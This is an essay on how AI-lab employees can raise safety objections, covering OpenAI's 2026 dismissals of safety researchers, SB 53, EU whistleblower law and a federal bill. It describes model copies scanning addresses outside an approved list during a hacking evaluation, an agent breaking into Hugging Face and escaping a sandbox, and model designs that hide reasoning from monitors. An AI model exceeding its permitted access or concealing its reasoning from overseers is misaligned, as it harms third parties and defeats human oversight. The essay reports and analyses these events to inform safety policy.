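Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to object that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. The New York Times saw the messages, and *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of its report.

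The employees had identified a real weakness, because OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on the evaluations that went wrong. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when OpenAI later replayed the incident with its new monitors, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The Times wrote that executives ignored the employees, but "overruled" seems more accurate, since the executives replied and gave a reason. The complaint was about monitoring in general, so it is better evidence of the executives' priorities than of who decided what on 27 June or 7 July.

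### An objection that someone has to answer

Ines's objection could fit on half a page. She writes that on Saturday afternoon one copy scanned 60 addresses outside the approved list, and she attaches the log. The reviewer blamed a faulty tool, but three other copies with the same tool scanned nothing. She estimates a 5% chance of a break-in before the run ends. She asks the company to remove the network tool from every copy until someone has explained the scanning. She says she would withdraw the objection if a fresh copy with the faulty tool also scanned addresses outside the list.

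A researcher's objection is much harder to dismiss than a general worry about safety if she requests something specific, short of a halt, and tells the company how to prove her wrong. Anyone who refuses then has to reject that particular request.

A researcher's objection should go to one named person who can stop the experiment, with a deputy to cover weekends. If the researcher posts it in a channel with two dozen colleagues, each of them may assume that someone else is dealing with it.

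The recipient also needs a deadline for replying in writing. Suppose the run has 48 hours left and the 5% risk of a break-in is spread evenly over them. If a break-in costs $20 million, as assumed earlier, each hour the run continues costs the company about $21,000 on average, whereas an hour's pause costs about $830. So the run should be on hold while she waits for a reply. If the company won't agree to that, the deadline has to be an hour or two, because by Monday evening the company would already have taken most of the risk.

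A written answer is useful even if it is a refusal. The executives at OpenAI wrote that the schedule came first, so anyone who reads the emails can see what the company chose. They might have chosen differently if they had known a board member would read the exchange.

If the recipient refuses or misses the deadline, Ines needs a route past her manager to someone who is not responsible for the launch. At OpenAI, access to the board does not seem to have been enough. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that staff began raising concerns about weak internal security with top leaders and the board before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. One source said that an executive moved a quarter of the company's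 production engineers to security work in August 2026.

Going to the board can also be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote a memo about protecting the company's secrets from foreign spies and sent it to the board after a major security incident. He says the personnel department gave him an official warning for doing so, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he disputes. This is mostly his own account, but whether or not he is right, a company can easily put in writing that employees may contact a particular board member without anyone's permission.

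Ines needs a record that she can lawfully keep. The objection, the log and the reply should stay in the company's systems, but she will lose access to them if the company dismisses her. She can keep a note at home of when she objected, to whom, and when they replied, without describing the model or the test. The company could make this easier by giving her a dated receipt that contains nothing confidential.

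### What the published policies offer

Until recently, outsiders could hardly compare companies' procedures for raising concerns. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only leading AI company to have published its policy, which it did after the row over its exit agreements, according to Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), a German organisation that supports whistleblowers. In the survey behind Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI and Anthropic said they had policies but kept them private, and the Chinese company Z.ai preferred not to answer.

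If only a company's staff can read its whistleblowing policy, job applicants can't read it before they join, and outside experts can't point out its gaps. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* adds that employees will probably raise most risks internally first, so a poor internal procedure affects more warnings than a poor external one.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* has separate processes for AI safety concerns and misconduct. This helps someone like Ines, because a dangerous evaluation may break no rule, and a misconduct channel might reject her complaint. OpenAI says the policy bans retaliation and protects employees' right to report to government agencies. In 2024 the company also said it had an anonymous hotline. It expanded the policy in January 2026, after criticism from outside experts. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a group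 that supports insiders at AI companies, called the new version the most comprehensive among the leading companies.

The policy encourages staff to raise concerns in ordinary conversation where possible, which is the right way to settle most disagreements. However, a conversation leaves no dated record, so an employee who has argued with colleagues for months may struggle to prove later what she said and when.

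Anthropic has since published a policy too, but it covers only suspected breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. AIWI notes that Anthropic deals with other misconduct and violations of law under separate policies, which it had not made public at the time. Anthropic updated the published policy in March 2026.

Ines might find that none of Anthropic's channels quite fits her problem. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes an emergency system for harmful uses of the company's services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of its safety commitments. A reviewer who wrongly clears a run may not have breached any commitment, and the forum is poorly suited to a problem that needs an answer within hours.

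The anonymous channel seems well designed for the reports it does accept. As Anthropic first set it up, an employee could use it from a personal device, even after leaving the company, and log in again with a random password to answer questions. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer by default, or to the board if the employee did not trust the officer. But anonymity protects an employee much better when hundreds of people could have made the complaint. If only Ines and two colleagues have seen the log, her manager can easily guess who reported it.

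A ban on retaliation also depends on who investigates. It would give Ines little protection if the executive who overruled her also decided whether her later dismissal was retaliation. In 2024, OpenAI reappointed Sam Altman to its board after an investigation into the events around his brief removal as chief executive. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators relevant information. The 13 current and former employees who called for a right to warn that year wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

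### A nuclear regulator's procedure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants, has long had a more formal procedure for staff who disagree with one of its official positions. The employee files a written "differing professional opinion". A small panel examines it, including one member chosen from a list the employee proposes. A senior manager then issues a written decision, which the employee can appeal to a higher official.

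In 2013, Michael Peck, an inspector who had worked at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure to argue that it should shut down until its owner proved that the plant could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency disagreed and rejected his appeal in September 2014, more than a year after he filed his objection, and the plant kept running while his case was reviewed.

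A year-long procedure is too slow for a run that ends on Monday, but it would have suited the two OpenAI employees, who complained about a general practice months before the break-in. A panel could have asked which tests lacked monitoring, what adding it would require and why the company could not delay the launch. If one panel member had come from the employees' own list, the executives would have found it harder to settle the matter by citing the schedule.

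A company could also use a panel like this after a disputed run, to decide whether the reviewer was right to restart it. The decision would come too late for Ines's own run, but the next tester would not have to argue the question from the beginning.

The comparison has limits, because the commission doesn't sell electricity and no competitor gains if it takes a year to decide. An AI company would want a decision within weeks. The procedure also can't remove the fear of retaliation.

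### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. AIWI had called the company's policy for raising concerns the most comprehensive in the industry.

All three had argued for keeping models monitorable, so that people could read a model's written reasoning and spot bad behaviour in it. The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal urging companies not to adopt them. Balesni posted a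 link to it in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist.

In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and sent him a version without company secrets. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in, and had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the logs, so Korbak was in touch with him too, on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

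On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in several employees, including these three, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in separate meetings at the same hour.

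The researchers have used posts and statements to describe the reasons they heard. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* and the Journal reported these accounts.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
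| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are normal security practice |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once |

Korbak says he received nothing in writing. He believes OpenAI fired him for raising concerns about monitorability, and Balesni has called the stated reasons a pretext.

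OpenAI denies this. In a note that The Indian Express (2026) published in full, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said there had been a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter covered, and that the company does not fire anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

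OpenAI has a reasonable case for strict rules. A rival would pay a great deal to know how Astra works, and a company can't check deleted messages for leaks. Spying is also a danger. On 13 October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The company may also have legal reasons not to discuss former employees in public, but it could still tell each of the three privately, in writing, which rule they broke and when.

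Nobody has publicly proved who gave The Information its story. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential, and all three researchers deny sharing secrets with outsiders. Neither side can produce the deleted disappearing messages, whether to clear the researchers or to prove OpenAI's case.

Both sides could also be partly right, if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in someone less outspoken. The best evidence would be how the company treated other employees who discussed work on Signal. If it warned dozens of them and fired only its critics, the rule looks like a pretext, but if it fired people who had never mentioned safety, its account is much more believable.

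In a letter of 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether it had fired anyone else who raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups. They requested answers by 13 November. Constantin reports that they also complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter had not mentioned the two employees' emails about monitoring.

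### The researchers' letter

A week after losing their jobs, the three wrote to OpenAI's board members and to its safety committees and advisers. The newsletter thezvi quotes their three requests. They asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to embed outside evaluators and not use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw. They also asked it to preserve the monitorability of its most advanced models and to support open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere.

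OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with all three. As thezvi points out, the company would have said so whether or not it meant it. Its actions since then are slightly better evidence of whether it did. On 22 October it announced the pilot review by METR and Redwood, though most of that work came before the dismissals. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

The three also warned that their dismissals had frightened former colleagues. Korbak told the Journal that some were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's worry that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". These claims come from people in a dispute with the company, and nobody has measured the effect. But it would be surprising if there were none, because even an employee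 who trusts OpenAI completely can't be sure of avoiding the same violation if she doesn't know which rule her colleagues were fired for breaking.

### What staff may tell an outside evaluator

Embedded evaluators rely on employees for information that is not in the documents. If any conversation could later count as a leak, careful employees will say as little as possible, and the evaluators will learn mainly what managers want them to know. The researchers' letter therefore asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

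Anthropic announced a rule of this kind in October, when it gave METR staff employee-like access. Under the rule, employees should share information with METR, except in certain categories, such as model architecture (how a model is built), where the company thinks the risk of a leak is high. This is much better than a general duty to be careful with sensitive information, because an employee can check whether a category applies before she speaks.

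Unfortunately, architecture is also what Balesni and Korbak were worried about. If a company adopts a design that hides a model's reasoning, the dangerous fact is itself the secret, so an employee who follows Anthropic's rule may be unable to explain the danger to METR. One solution is to let her tell METR that it should ask the company about the design, without giving details. The company could then show the design to one or two evaluators under stricter conditions, or refuse, in which case the evaluators could at least report the refusal.

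Suppose an evaluator asks Ines over lunch on Monday about the scanning. She needs to know whether she may show the log or continue the conversation by text message, and whom to ask if she isn't sure. If that person gives her written permission, she should be safe even if the permission was a mistake. The company should also tell her what happens if she makes an honest mistake herself. OpenAI's research leaders promised to be "extremely forgiving" of such mistakes, but employees will find it hard to rely on that promise without knowing what the three researchers did.

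Staff should be able to raise objections with an evaluator in private interviews as well as through a channel that the company can read. The readable channel protects secrets and gives both sides a record, which would have been useful in October. But Ines may not want her manager to read that she thinks he restarted a dangerous run to save the launch. In a private interview, staff could talk freely about decisions and behaviour but not about how the model works. Someone determined to leak secrets could abuse these interviews, but they could already leak to a journalist.

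### Staff letters

Many colleagues who object together are harder to dismiss than three people. The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July. Wang later put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of the staff at the leading companies.

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both endorsed the idea of pacing in September. The term came from the statement, which had also shown that many of their own employees would support them. But METR's report on the break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic came between the statement and the endorsements, so we can't tell how much effect the statement had by itself. It was also addressed to governments and the industry, and included no request for any company to stop a particular test.

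An older letter had a much clearer effect. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring him back, and he returned within days. Such a letter works when the company could not survive losing everyone who signed it, and safety staff rarely have that leverage. This letter also helped defeat a board that was trying to control its chief executive. The publication Transformer found that several of the company's best-known safety researchers, including Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, appeared not to have signed it.

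A small group might have more power over a single evaluation than 1,386 people have over the industry. If Ines and the only two colleagues who understand the hacking test all refused to launch it until the company had fixed the sandbox, their manager would have to listen or find someone else. This works best before the run starts, because once the 400 copies are running, they can continue without anyone's help.

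### Resignation

In May 2024, Transformer listed eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI, two of whom the company had reportedly fired. Leike wrote that he had "reached a breaking point" with the leadership over priorities. Kokotajlo had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. Their departures did not save the Superalignment team, but Kokotajlo's refusal to sign his exit agreement helped to expose terms that the company then dropped.

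Coxon's resignation in September 2026 had a larger effect on public debate. METR's report on the break-in had alarmed him, and he left days later, warning that AI could kill everyone. Within about a week, Amodei and Altman had promised to let outside evaluators into their companies. Coxon probably sped this up, but he had no control over what the companies offered. Most people who shared his fears would want far more than embedded evaluators.

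A threat to resign can be more useful than the resignation, because the company can still change its mind. The two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring had months to make such a threat, although executives who wanted the models out on time might have let them leave. Ines has one day, and if she resigns on Sunday, the 400 copies will keep running and the person who knows most about the scanning will no longer be able to read the logs.

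## Reporting a danger to a regulator or the public

Ines could also keep her job and warn a regulator or the public. Whistleblower laws protect some employees who do this from retaliation, such as dismissal, but they don't let her stop the run. An official who receives her email on Sunday evening will probably open it on Monday, so her report is more likely to change the next test than this one.

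If a researcher halted all 400 copies without permission and wrote to a regulator the same afternoon, the company could discipline her for the halt and argue that it was not punishing her for the letter. A researcher who wants legal protection for a report should avoid combining it with an unauthorized act.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies not to punish anyone who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other routes had failed, but accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous channel if one existed.

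### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its special protections cover those companies' employees who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include losing control of a model in a way that kills or injures someone. Ines very probably qualifies because she tests whether a model can hack, and Tomas very probably does too. Her colleague who helped train the model may not qualify, and contractors and outside evaluators do not.

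A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control.

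The report can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a safety colleague with authority to investigate. Luskin (2025) says in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The list leaves out journalists and outside evaluators such as METR. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI cited conversations with METR when it fired him in October, and the list would not have covered those conversations.

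If the company punishes Ines, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same anyway. A judge who has reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated can issue a temporary order to stop it, which stays in force during an appeal. If Ines wins, she can recover her legal fees. Luskin criticises the law for not spelling out back pay or damages, although it lets employees use other California remedies.

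Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. That timetable would suit a complaint about general practice, like the one two OpenAI employees made about monitoring, but Ines's first update might arrive weeks after her run had ended.

Early drafts of SB 53 covered every employee, contractor, board member and corporate officer. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, legislators narrowed this to safety staff, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation. It also reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to address opposition. The governor's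 expert panel had recommended covering contractors and third parties.

Nobody has shown which company asked for which change. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he could not recall many of the details. His communications director said the changes came from discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

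An employee's report can be protected even if no harm has happened yet, although the newspaper lists such reports as unprotected. The definition of catastrophic risk covers foreseeable harm, and the employee needs only reasonable cause for her belief. Several kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, but that definition determines which jobs qualify for protection and does not limit what those employees may report.

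The size of the harm is a bigger problem. Suppose an OpenAI tester had predicted the July break-in at Hugging Face exactly. The break-in caused no known deaths or injuries, and a billion dollars of damage would be hard to show. To claim the special protection, the tester would have needed to argue that the same weakness could lead to something far worse. That argument may well have been correct, but it would have been much harder to support with a log.

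A researcher's best legal route may be to report that the company has broken its own published safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Under an older California statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, any employee can report a violation of law, whatever their job. So if a company's framework says a cyber evaluation must pause when there is unexplained scanning, an employee can report the company for ignoring the scanning, even if the likely damage is far below a billion dollars. This also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

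### Europe and the AI Act

EU law protects many more people, but only for reports about breaches of law. Directive 2019/1937 covers employees, contractors, trainees, shareholders and former staff who learn of a breach through their work. Since 2 August 2026, it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

The AI Office, which supervises makers of general-purpose models for the European Commission, opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through the channel. For the first eight months, the EU's whistleblower directive did not cover reports that concerned only breaches of the AI Act, so people making them had to rely mainly on anonymity for protection.

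Lawyers could argue either way about how the AI Act applies to a dangerous evaluation of an unreleased model. The Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model. Systemic risks are large-scale risks to things like public health, safety and security. But the Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

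The directive makes this uncertainty less dangerous for the employee. To be protected, she needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach that the directive covers. The breach may have happened already or be very likely to happen. If the company punishes her after she reports, it has to prove that it acted for another reason. The amount of any compensation depends on national law.

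European law also gives better protection to employees who disclose confidential evidence. An employee who meets the directive's conditions can reveal a trade secret if she reasonably believes this is necessary to expose the breach. She is still liable for a separate crime, such as hacking into a system to get the evidence. She can go to an authority without telling the company first, and to a journalist if the authorities fail to act in time or if there is an imminent danger to the public interest.

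A researcher in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report, but the EU whistleblower directive gives her little protection if her American employer then fires her. Google DeepMind's staff in London are also outside the EU, but they have protection under British law. The Employment Rights Act 1996 covers reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, whether or not anyone has broken a law.

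### The bill in Congress

No US federal law specifically protects AI employees who report a danger. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* says that employees of listed companies may be protected under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if they report securities fraud or a violation of Securities and Exchange Commission rules. Anthropic's staff may have gained this protection when the company went public in November. It could cover an employee who reasonably believed that Anthropic had misled shareholders about a dangerous test, but a report about the danger alone would not be enough.

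The US *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in Congress on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, regardless of the size of the model or company.

Under the bill, employees could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI, a legal research organisation, considers this last category the most important part of the bill, because an employee would not have to identify a law that the company had broken.

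The wording concerns the company's response as well as the danger, so Ines would need to reasonably believe that the company had failed to deal with the problem properly. Her half-page objection would help, since a written refusal shows that the company knew about the scanning and chose to continue.

A researcher could take her report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or someone with authority inside the company. If the company retaliated, she could complain to the Department of Labor, and go to a federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, along with double back pay, damages and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

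Back pay may be a small part of what Ines lost. If she earned $300,000 a year and waited two years for a decision, double back pay would be $1.2 million before interest, but in the earlier example she also had $5 million of unvested equity. The bill does not mention equity, though a court might restore it through reinstatement or as another "appropriate remedy".

AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) proposes three additions. Courts could order a company to stop retaliating once there was reasonable cause to believe it had retaliated, as they already can in California. Companies could not use confidentiality agreements to discourage protected reports. Employees could go public if other channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious.

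*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups backed the bill in a letter to the chairman of the committee responsible. In June 2026, Grassley and Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

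Lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the defence bill in late November, but the additions described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) concern chip exports. If Congress passes neither version of the proposal before its term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

### Ines's case under three laws

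Suppose the reviewer has restarted the run, and Ines still estimates a 5% chance that an agent will break into another firm's systems. She expects a break-in to cause $100 million in losses across everyone affected, and no deaths. Scanning addresses is not clearly illegal, and her only evidence is a confidential log. She reports the danger to an authority, and the company fires her.

| Question | SB 53 | EU law | Federal bill, if passed |
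|---|---|---|---|
| Is she covered? | Yes, because of her safety role | Yes, if she works in the EU | Yes |
| Does the danger count? | Probably not at $100 million; yes if the company broke its own framework | Arguably, as a breach of the duty to reduce systemic risk | Probably, if it threatens public safety or national security |
| Whom may she tell? | The Attorney General, a federal authority, certain people in the company | The company, a national authority, the AI Office; the public in limited cases | The company, a regulator, law enforcement, Congress |
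| What must she show? | Reasonable cause for her belief, and that her report contributed to the dismissal | Reasonable grounds, a report and a dismissal; the company must justify the dismissal | A reasonable belief, and that her report contributed to the dismissal |
| What could she win? | A court order, legal fees and other California remedies | Compensation and temporary relief under national law | Her job, double back pay, damages and legal costs |
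| May she stop the run? | No | No | No |

Ines might try to meet California's threshold by reporting a worse scenario, such as what she estimates is a one-in-a-thousand chance that an agent disables a hospital network and more than 50 people die. The statute does not say whether a risk that small is "material", so she would have to guess before sending her report.

The federal bill has a lower threshold, but Ines's employer could argue that a break-in at one company does not endanger public safety. Federal employees have been protected for decades when they report a "substantial and specific danger". In the case of Teresa Chambers, a police chief who had warned that short staffing was making parks less safe, the Federal Circuit considered how likely, how soon and how serious the harm might be. Ines can address all three. She estimates a 5% chance of harm within 48 hours, with losses of $100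 million, and she has a log.

Chambers's case also shows how slowly protection can work. Her agency fired her in 2004, and the board that hears federal employees' appeals did not order it to take her back until 2011.

Ines also takes a risk if she shares the confidential log, because she will find out whether she was allowed to share it only after she has done so. Federal trade-secret immunity would not clearly cover a report about a lawful test. SB 53 stops a company from using a contract to block a protected report, but this doesn't help her if the danger is too small to qualify.

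If an agent breaks in, someone may have committed a crime, and Ines can report it as a suspected violation. A law that protects only reports of violations therefore protects her more after the victim has been harmed than before.

Legislators find dangers that break no law harder to cover because judging a danger means assessing a forecast. A judge can compare a company's conduct with a rule, but a forecast is often assessed after everyone knows whether it came true. If nothing happened, a sensible warning may look hysterical. It is best to judge the warning by what the employee knew at the time, as with a decision to stop a run. Waiting for legislators to ban each dangerous experiment would be much worse, because the experiments change faster than the law.

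Some states already protect such warnings. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and relies on the state's existing whistleblower statute. That statute covers a reasonable belief in "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", without California's minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Illinois has protected reports to government agencies about similar dangers since January 2025, although Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among states. Ines would have a better argument in either state than under SB 53's catastrophic-risk provision.

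Federal action could also weaken state law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations, as the San Francisco Public Press reported.

### Trade secrets, security and mistaken reports

Companies worry that a whistleblower law covering more people will be misused by more of them. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that he took seriously the companies' wish to protect trade secrets and avoid disputes caused by whistleblowers. Anthropic supported SB 53, while two business groups opposed it and three others wanted amendments, though their positions concerned the whole bill.

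The law already addresses part of the trade-secret concern. Reports go to officials, and California exempts them from public-records requests. Officials must also strongly consider trade secrets and cybersecurity before passing a report to another part of government.

The security concern is stronger, because a log that shows how an agent escaped a sandbox could teach somebody else to do it, and government computers can be hacked. Ines could reduce this risk by describing the danger in general terms and letting the official inspect the log at the company. But an official may ignore a report without evidence, and inspecting the log on site gives the company time to prepare. There should be a secure way to submit the log when the company might destroy it.

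Some reports will be mistaken. For example, the scanning might be part of a planned exercise that nobody told Ines about. But a report doesn't halt anything by itself, so a mistaken report normally harms the company much less than a mistaken halt. So it makes sense to protect an employee who reports a 5% risk, even if the company wouldn't let her stop a run over the same risk.

A few mistaken reports are tolerable, but thousands could bury the important ones. Some employees might also report a danger to make themselves harder to dismiss. SB 53 lets the company prove it had independent reasons for the dismissal, though it may struggle to meet the standard of proof if it kept poor records. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual anonymised report on the warnings the office has reviewed, which should give a better idea of how common the problem is.

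### Evidence from other industries

Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* points out that Congress has often passed whistleblower laws for one industry at a time. The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways. Those federal laws all protect contractors, and they cover reports of hazards that break no law. This is decent evidence that an industry can operate under broader rules than California's, but it doesn't show how many accidents those rules prevented.

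The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals such as Enron's, has a discouraging record. Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined the first three years of retaliation claims under the act and found that only 3.6% of employees won at the initial stage and 6.5% won on appeal. Some of the losing claims were presumably weak, but Moberly also found that officials read the law's protections narrowly. That is worrying for SB 53, because a company can challenge an employee's job description or her estimate of the damage before anyone considers why it fired her.

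In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged corporate frauds. Of the employees who exposed a fraud and gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their duties change significantly. That figure covers only people who spoke up, so it doesn't measure how many others kept quiet.

The evidence on financial rewards in the same study is more encouraging. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. Under the False Claims Act, a healthcare employee who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of the money the government recovers. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

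These studies mostly concern fraud, which leaves false records and a measurable loss, while a warning that prevents a break-in leaves almost nothing to measure. There is fair evidence that rewards encourage people to report what they know and that formal protections often fail in practice, but very little evidence on whether a whistleblower law would make AI evaluations safer.

### Paying for reports

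The federal AI bill offers whistleblowers no rewards, whereas the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10–30% of the money it collects in large cases. If California paid 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation, Ines would receive $300,000, which is 6% of the unvested equity she might lose.

Paying whistleblowers a percentage of the penalty also gives them a reason to wait. If Ines warns an official in time and the company fixes the sandbox, there may be no penalty to share, whereas the penalty could be much larger if she waits until an agent has attacked a hospital. A fixed payment for a warning that an independent panel judges useful would be better, though people would still have an incentive to exaggerate. Replacing the salary and equity that someone loses through retaliation seems safer than offering a reward, because it covers the loss without making a false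 alarm profitable.

### A right to refuse

Some workers can refuse a dangerous task without losing their jobs. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a wire screen high above a factory floor, less than two weeks after a colleague fell through it and died. The US Supreme Court upheld a rule that protected them. But the court noted that the rule gave employees no power to make their employer fix the hazard or clear other people from the area.

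That rule covers danger to the worker, and Ines is in no danger at her desk. Federal trucking law is a closer precedent. It allows a driver to refuse to operate a vehicle if its condition would make a reasonable person fear serious injury to the driver or the public, provided the driver has first asked the employer to correct it. New York's whistleblower statute also protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to the public.

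A right to refuse unsafe AI work could let a tester decline to launch or supervise a run for a stated safety reason, without losing pay while someone independent reviewed the refusal. Because the company could usually ask a colleague to do the work, a mistaken refusal would cause little disruption, but even a justified one would do little to protect people outside the company. A refusal can make a run more dangerous if the company replaces a worried expert with someone who does not know what to look for. Companies should have to tell the replacement why the first tester refused.

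### A government power to suspend

A regulator could stop a company even if every manager wanted to continue. The AI Act lets the European Commission restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the EU market, or withdraw or recall it. This power is much better suited to released models than to short tests inside a laboratory.

American proposals also mostly concern release. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain models before releasing them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more, and release would generally depend on following its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. This protects the company from a slow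 agency, but a lack of staff could allow a model to be released before the review is finished.

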